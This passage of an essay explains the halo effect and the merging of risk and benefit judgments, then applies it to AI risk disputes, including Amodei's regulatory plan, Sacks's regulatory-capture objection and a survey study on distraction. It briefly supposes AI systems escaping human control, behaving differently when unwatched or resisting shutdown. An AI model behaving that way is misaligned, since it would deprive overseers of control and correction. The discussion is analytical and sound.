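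The results don't show that people who dislike thinking are better at keeping questions separate. Their average ratings were slightly above the middle of the scale for almost everything, including both the harms and the benefits of pesticides. If some people tick high numbers throughout a survey and others tick low ones, ratings of harm and benefit will correlate positively even if nobody has thought about either. The people who enjoyed thinking may have merged the questions, or they may have had well-informed reasons to believe that vaccines do much good and little harm.

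People may be less likely to merge separate questions when they know the subject. Yudkowsky's post describes a study by Yoav Ganzach in which financial analysts judged familiar stocks with higher returns to be riskier, as standard economic theory predicts. They tended to judge unfamiliar stocks as good or bad overall, with high returns and low risk or the reverse. One reader argued in the analysts' defense that the usual link between risk and return may not hold for stocks that few informed people trade. Studies comparing experts with the public on other kinds of risk have had mixed results, according to Sleboda and Lagerkvist.

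Warning people about the error probably doesn't help much. Most of Nisbett and Wilson's students denied that liking the instructor had influenced their other ratings, and those who saw the cold version thought instead that his accent and appearance had made them dislike him. Many still denied the influence when the researchers questioned them afterwards. One student said, "Before he even began talking, I made my judgment about his appearance". In 1981, Wilson, Christopher Wetzel and a third colleague found that telling people about the halo effect in advance didn't protect them from it.

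Changing how people make the judgments seems more promising. In 2019 Daniel Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony recommended that organisations facing a big decision list the important attributes in advance, score each one separately, and discuss an overall verdict only once all the scores are in. This is close to Yudkowsky's notebook, but it also fixes the order of the steps. Its support comes largely from research on job interviews, where structured scoring tends to predict performance better than a general impression does.

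A stricter method is to hide information that shouldn't matter. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by David Landy and Harold Sigall in which male students gave an essay a higher mark if they believed an attractive woman had written it, especially if the essay was poor. A marker who never sees a photograph of the writer can't make this mistake. Nisbett and Wilson drew the same lesson about blind review of academic work.

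An engineer estimating a reactor's chance of a meltdown could study the cooling system and the controls without seeing the waste figures. Dividing the questions between two people isn't enough if both know everything about the design, since each can still answer from the same overall impression. Hiding the waste figures removes useful evidence when low waste is a clue to the reactor's age and therefore its safety. The engineer can avoid most of that loss by writing down a first estimate, then looking at the waste figures and recording a reason for any change.

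## What does the argument change in disputes about AI risk?

Yudkowsky's essay doesn't mention AI, but he had already admitted to making a similar mistake about it. In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, a chapter he drafted seven months before the essay, Yudkowsky (2006) recalls his early views of future technologies. He expected the largest benefits from AI, and it gave him "not the least anxiety". He expected less from biotechnology than from nanotechnology, but worried more about an engineered virus. After working through the problems in more detail, he held much the same view of the benefits, but his worries had reversed, and the technologies with the most to offer now seemed to have the most difficult risks.

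One man's memory of changing his mind isn't much evidence about anybody else. It does show that a high estimate of AI's benefits is compatible with very different estimates of its dangers. Disputes about AI risk tend to run together at least six questions:

| Question | What would help answer it |
|---|---|
| How capable will AI systems become, and when? | Tests of what they can do, and how fast the results improve |
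| How likely are they to escape human control? | Tests of how they behave when they believe nobody is watching |
| How large are the benefits? | Clinical trials of drugs that AI helped to find |
| What harm does AI do now? | A hiring program's error rates for different groups of applicants |
| What motives do the speakers have? | What they stand to gain or lose |
| What policy should a government adopt? | Answers to the other questions, the effects of each rule, and values |

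The same fact can be evidence on several questions and carry a different weight on each. On 30 November 2026, the AI company Anthropic disclosed that unreleased versions of its model Claude had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but that it alarmed cryptographers enough for them to form an emergency review group. The discovery is strong evidence about capability but weaker evidence about present harm, since nobody can yet run the attack. It is barely relevant to whether Claude would resist a shutdown.

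In a public debate, the audience votes once on all of this. In June 2023 the Munk Debates, a Canadian series, held one in Toronto on whether AI research and development poses an existential threat. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that it does, against the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell. About two-thirds of the audience agreed with the motion beforehand, and slightly fewer agreed afterwards. Because the series awards victory to whichever side gains votes, LeCun and Mitchell won, although most of the audience still agreed with the motion. The motion also didn't specify how likely a threat has to be, so someone who put the chance of extinction at 1% and someone who put it at 50% could both have voted yes.

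### Cures and catastrophes

People who hear that AI may be catastrophic sometimes reply that it will cure diseases. Both claims could be true, and they may support each other. A system that can find cures that have eluded thousands of biologists is very capable, so it could do more damage if somebody misused it or it escaped control. Capability is a common cause of the benefit and the danger, as age was of low waste and safety in the reactor example, but here evidence of the benefit should raise the estimate of danger. Feeling good about cures would lower that estimate instead.

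In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicts that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. He says its risks are serious because the technology is so powerful, and lists loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption. Amodei has a commercial interest in people believing that his product is powerful, but the argument doesn't depend on who makes it. Anyone who accepts the prediction about diseases needs to explain why the same power would be harmless.

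AI might cure diseases through narrow programs that predict how molecules behave and can't do much else. Or the cures might come from general systems that spend years faithfully carrying out what medical researchers ask, which would be some evidence that people can control them. In that case the cures would raise the estimate of capability and lower the estimate of how often capable systems go wrong, and it isn't clear which effect would be larger. The claim "AI will cure diseases" is too vague to settle this, because the answer depends on which AI finds the cures and how.

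The reply is much better as an argument about policy. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If slowing AI down delays cures, some people will die who would otherwise have lived, and anyone who proposes a slowdown has to count them. These deaths are a reason not to delay, but they give us no reason to think that the systems are safe.

Some surveys make it hard to express both views. The Pew Research Center has asked Americans to say, on a single scale, whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. A person who expects miracle cures and a serious risk of disaster would probably choose "equally", and so would a person who expects nothing much to happen. Researchers who want to know whether people merge risk and benefit have to ask about each separately.

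### How much does "overhyped" change?

"AI is overhyped" is a better reply to a warning, because the danger depends on how capable AI is. If AI systems will never be able to outwit people, nobody needs to worry that they will. How much the reply should lower our estimate of the danger depends on how much it lowers our estimate of AI's capability.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance that AI will be far more capable than people by 2040, and a 20% chance that such AI would escape control. Ignoring weaker systems, she puts the chance of both at 12%. A skeptic then persuades her that the industry exaggerates, and she lowers the 60% to 30%, which halves the chance of both to 6%. That is still far too high to ignore when the outcome is a catastrophe. To make the danger negligible, the skeptic has to show that very capable AI is nearly impossible or that people could easily control it,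 and showing that some companies exaggerate doesn't establish either.

If the skeptic's point is about timing, it changes less. If the same systems arrived in 2060 instead, people would have twenty more years to learn how to control them, which should lower the risk somewhat but not remove it.

"Overhyped" can also refer to share prices, and investors can overpay for a company whose technology works. Hype makes some present harms worse. A hospital that believes an unreliable program is accurate will rely on it more, and hurt more patients, than one that knows the program's limits. So a critic with good evidence that AI is worse than advertised should worry less about losing control of it and more about people trusting it too much.

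Amodei complains that his warnings and his support for regulation get him accused of "hype, 'doomerism', or regulatory capture". The accusation of hype is mostly about capability, doomerism is about how he judges the danger, and regulatory capture is about who gains from the rules he wants. Someone could be right about one of these accusations and wrong about the other two.

### Do warnings about extinction distract people?

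Some critics say that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does, such as reproducing bias. They treat attention as a scale on which one worry can rise only if the other falls. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online survey experiments with 10,800 people. The researchers showed participants news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasized its benefits, then asked how concerned they were about various risks.

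Reading headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. Participants were much more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophe, whatever they had read. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes said that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" make people less alert to present problems, and Gilardi argued that public debate shouldn't be "either-or".

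This is good evidence against the version of the distraction claim in which the distraction is automatic. The experiments measured what people said soon after reading a few headlines. Critics may be more concerned about a legislature's time or a foundation's budget over several years, both of which are limited. A committee can't spend the same hour of a hearing on both extinction and hiring software. Concern about one risk could also lead to action on the other, for instance if a hearing about extinction leads to testing rules that also catch biased software. A survey experiment can't show which of these happens more often, and finding out would require looking at hearings and grants.

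Even if talk of extinction did take money from work on bias, that would be a reason to divide the money differently, but it wouldn't change the probability of extinction. The same reasoning applies to people who worry about extinction and dismiss present harms because they are smaller, since a biased hiring program deprives people of jobs whether or not a later system escapes control.

Hoes announced the result on social media with a reference to "sci-fi doom". *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong post about the study, objects strongly to the phrase but accepts the finding. It argues that if Hoes was biased against people who worry about extinction, the bias should have pushed the result the other way. This is a sensible use of a researcher's attitude, which here gives readers a reason to trust the finding more.

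### Amodei, Sacks and regulatory capture

On the day Anthropic disclosed the encryption attack, Amodei published a plan for American legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Its main elements are risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and control over the general pace of progress. According to VandeHei and Allen, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and the government could block training or releases. Amodei considers stopping AI development altogether both infeasible and undesirable.

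David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called the plan obvious "regulatory capture". The term describes regulation that serves the companies it was supposed to restrain, often by keeping out their competitors. Sacks said the rules would impose fixed costs that a large laboratory with one family of models can absorb but businesses that build many small custom models can't.

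This is a serious objection to the plan. If an audit costs the same for every model, it will take a larger share of a small developer's budget than of Anthropic's, whatever Amodei intends. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, Sacks also objects to the rules starting at 10²⁵ FLOPs (the arithmetic operations used to train a model) when leading models use roughly 10²⁷. Anyone who knows how much computing companies use could check those figures. If they are right, the cutoff is a hundred times too low to single out the leaders.

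Sacks does not reject every rule either. In October he wrote a post about an earlier draft bill, which he said Anthropic had written. He conceded that some of the bill's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", meaning those that build the most advanced models. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces the post. This disagreement is about scope, and legislators could largely settle it by raising the cutoff.

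Kahn (2026) responds to Sacks on the same question in *David Sacks accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei of trying to create a DMV*, arguing that licensing doesn't necessarily lead to capture and that many industries thrive despite safety regulation. (The DMV is the state office that issues driving licences in the US, and is known for its queues.) VandeHei and Allen add that safety advocates have long worried about small models too, especially those that anyone can download and alter. If small models are dangerous, exempting them also carries a risk. These arguments all belong under policy, and readers can assess them without knowing Amodei's motives.

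The charge of capture also bears on how far to trust Amodei, and the likelihood ratio from the murder case can measure the effect. An expert with nothing to gain might warn the public 80% of the time if the risk were large and 20% of the time if it were small. That warning would have a ratio of 4 in favour of a large risk. An executive who profits from alarm might warn 90% of the time if the risk were large and 75% of the time if it were small. That warning would have a ratio of only 1.2, so it would be nearly worthless as evidence. It would be evidence of a small risk only if the executive were more likely to warn when the risk was small, and a motive to exaggerate doesn't imply that.

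Amodei's motives are a factual question too, with evidence on both sides. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei first called for a slowdown. But Anthropic has also pushed back its release schedule and put off the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. A delay costs money, though it costs a leader less than a company struggling to catch up. Karpf keeps these questions separate rather well. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, is willing to suppose that Amodei's concern is genuine, and still doesn't want the industry to regulate itself. Sacks deserves the same scrutiny, because he is a venture capitalist who has spent much of his career among start-ups, the businesses he says the rules would hurt.

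To judge the size of the risk, the obvious step is to look for evidence that doesn't depend on Amodei's word. OpenAI's leaders called for shared limits on the same day, but this is weaker corroboration than it looks, because rules that only large companies can afford would help OpenAI too. VandeHei and Allen report that many people at both companies believe their most powerful internal models are no longer safe to release, and that some want to stop training new ones. Capture is a worse explanation for these employees' views, because they would probably lose a good deal if training stopped. They could still be wrong, but it is hard to see how they would be seeking an advantage over start-ups.

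Sacks gave his view on the size of the risk separately. In September he told a reporter for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* that "this is becoming a panic". He may be right, but to show it he needs evidence about AI systems, which the compliance costs of small businesses don't provide.

Sacks does need to show that he is right about the danger, because his policy depends on it. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks would rather rely on product liability, which makes companies pay for the harm their products do, than on government approval. Liability is a reasonable way to discourage harms that a company can afford to pay for. It works badly for a disaster that would bankrupt the company many times over, and not at all for one that leaves nobody to sue. So the case for liability is much weaker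 if Amodei is right about the danger than if Sacks is. The two men can't settle the policy without returning to the question of how great the danger is, which the charge of "regulatory capture" leaves open.

### When the people merging questions are worried about AI

Safety advocates can make the same mistakes. Someone frightened of AI may doubt that it will cure anything, or assume that Sacks must be wrong about start-ups because he is relaxed about extinction. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes often about AI risk, comes close to a milder version of these mistakes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says the most frustrating thing about Amodei's essays is that they open with AI's great potential and with assurances that all will be well if everyone does their job. He is right that Amodei asserts these assurances more than he argues for them. But AI's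 potential is relevant to choosing a policy, so it belongs in an essay about what the law should be.

Bias is another reason to expect errors on every side. Herd (2026), in *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory*, argues that bias has more influence where there is less direct evidence, as in predictions about AI's effects. Herd, who studied the brain basis of cognitive bias before moving to AI safety, thinks the bias could run in either direction, since some people want a bright future and others take pride in being "willing to look doom in the face". In the experiments he reviews, people's existing views often shift how they select, judge or remember evidence by around 10%. He suspects that these effects multiply, in which case three shifts of 10% would combine into one of about 33%. He acknowledges that this is partly guesswork. Most of the experiments used simple tasks,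 often about politics, and nobody knows how well the results apply to people who think about AI professionally.

According to Herd, expertise doesn't usually help, because it gives people better arguments for what they already believe. Yudkowsky warned about this in his 2006 chapter, writing that readers who learn about a bias and then look for it only in opponents become worse at changing their own minds. People can say "You only believe that because of the affect heuristic" merely to help their side win the dispute.

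Even careful separate tallies can mislead when the answers depend on one another, as waste and safety did for the reactor. Suppose an analyst estimates a 50% chance that AI becomes far more capable than people and a 20% chance that people lose control of AI. She multiplies them and gets a 10% chance of both. But her 20% might be an average of two cases, 35% if AI becomes that capable and 5% if it doesn't. The chance of both is then 50% of 35%, or 17.5%, so she underestimated it by almost half even though each of her estimates was correct. She could have avoided this by asking how likely people are to lose control *if* AI becomes far more capable than they are.

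The size of the risk also depends on the policy. Amodei objects to people who treat the chance of an AI disaster as fixed, because he thinks it depends on how carefully companies build AI and how governments regulate them. This complicates the reactor example, in which the engineer could estimate the chance of a meltdown first and leave the decision for later. Anyone estimating the risk from AI needs to state which rules they assume. One analyst might say 5%, assuming that Congress passes something like Amodei's plan, and another might say 20%, assuming that it doesn't. They would seem to disagree about the technology when they had only assumed different policies.
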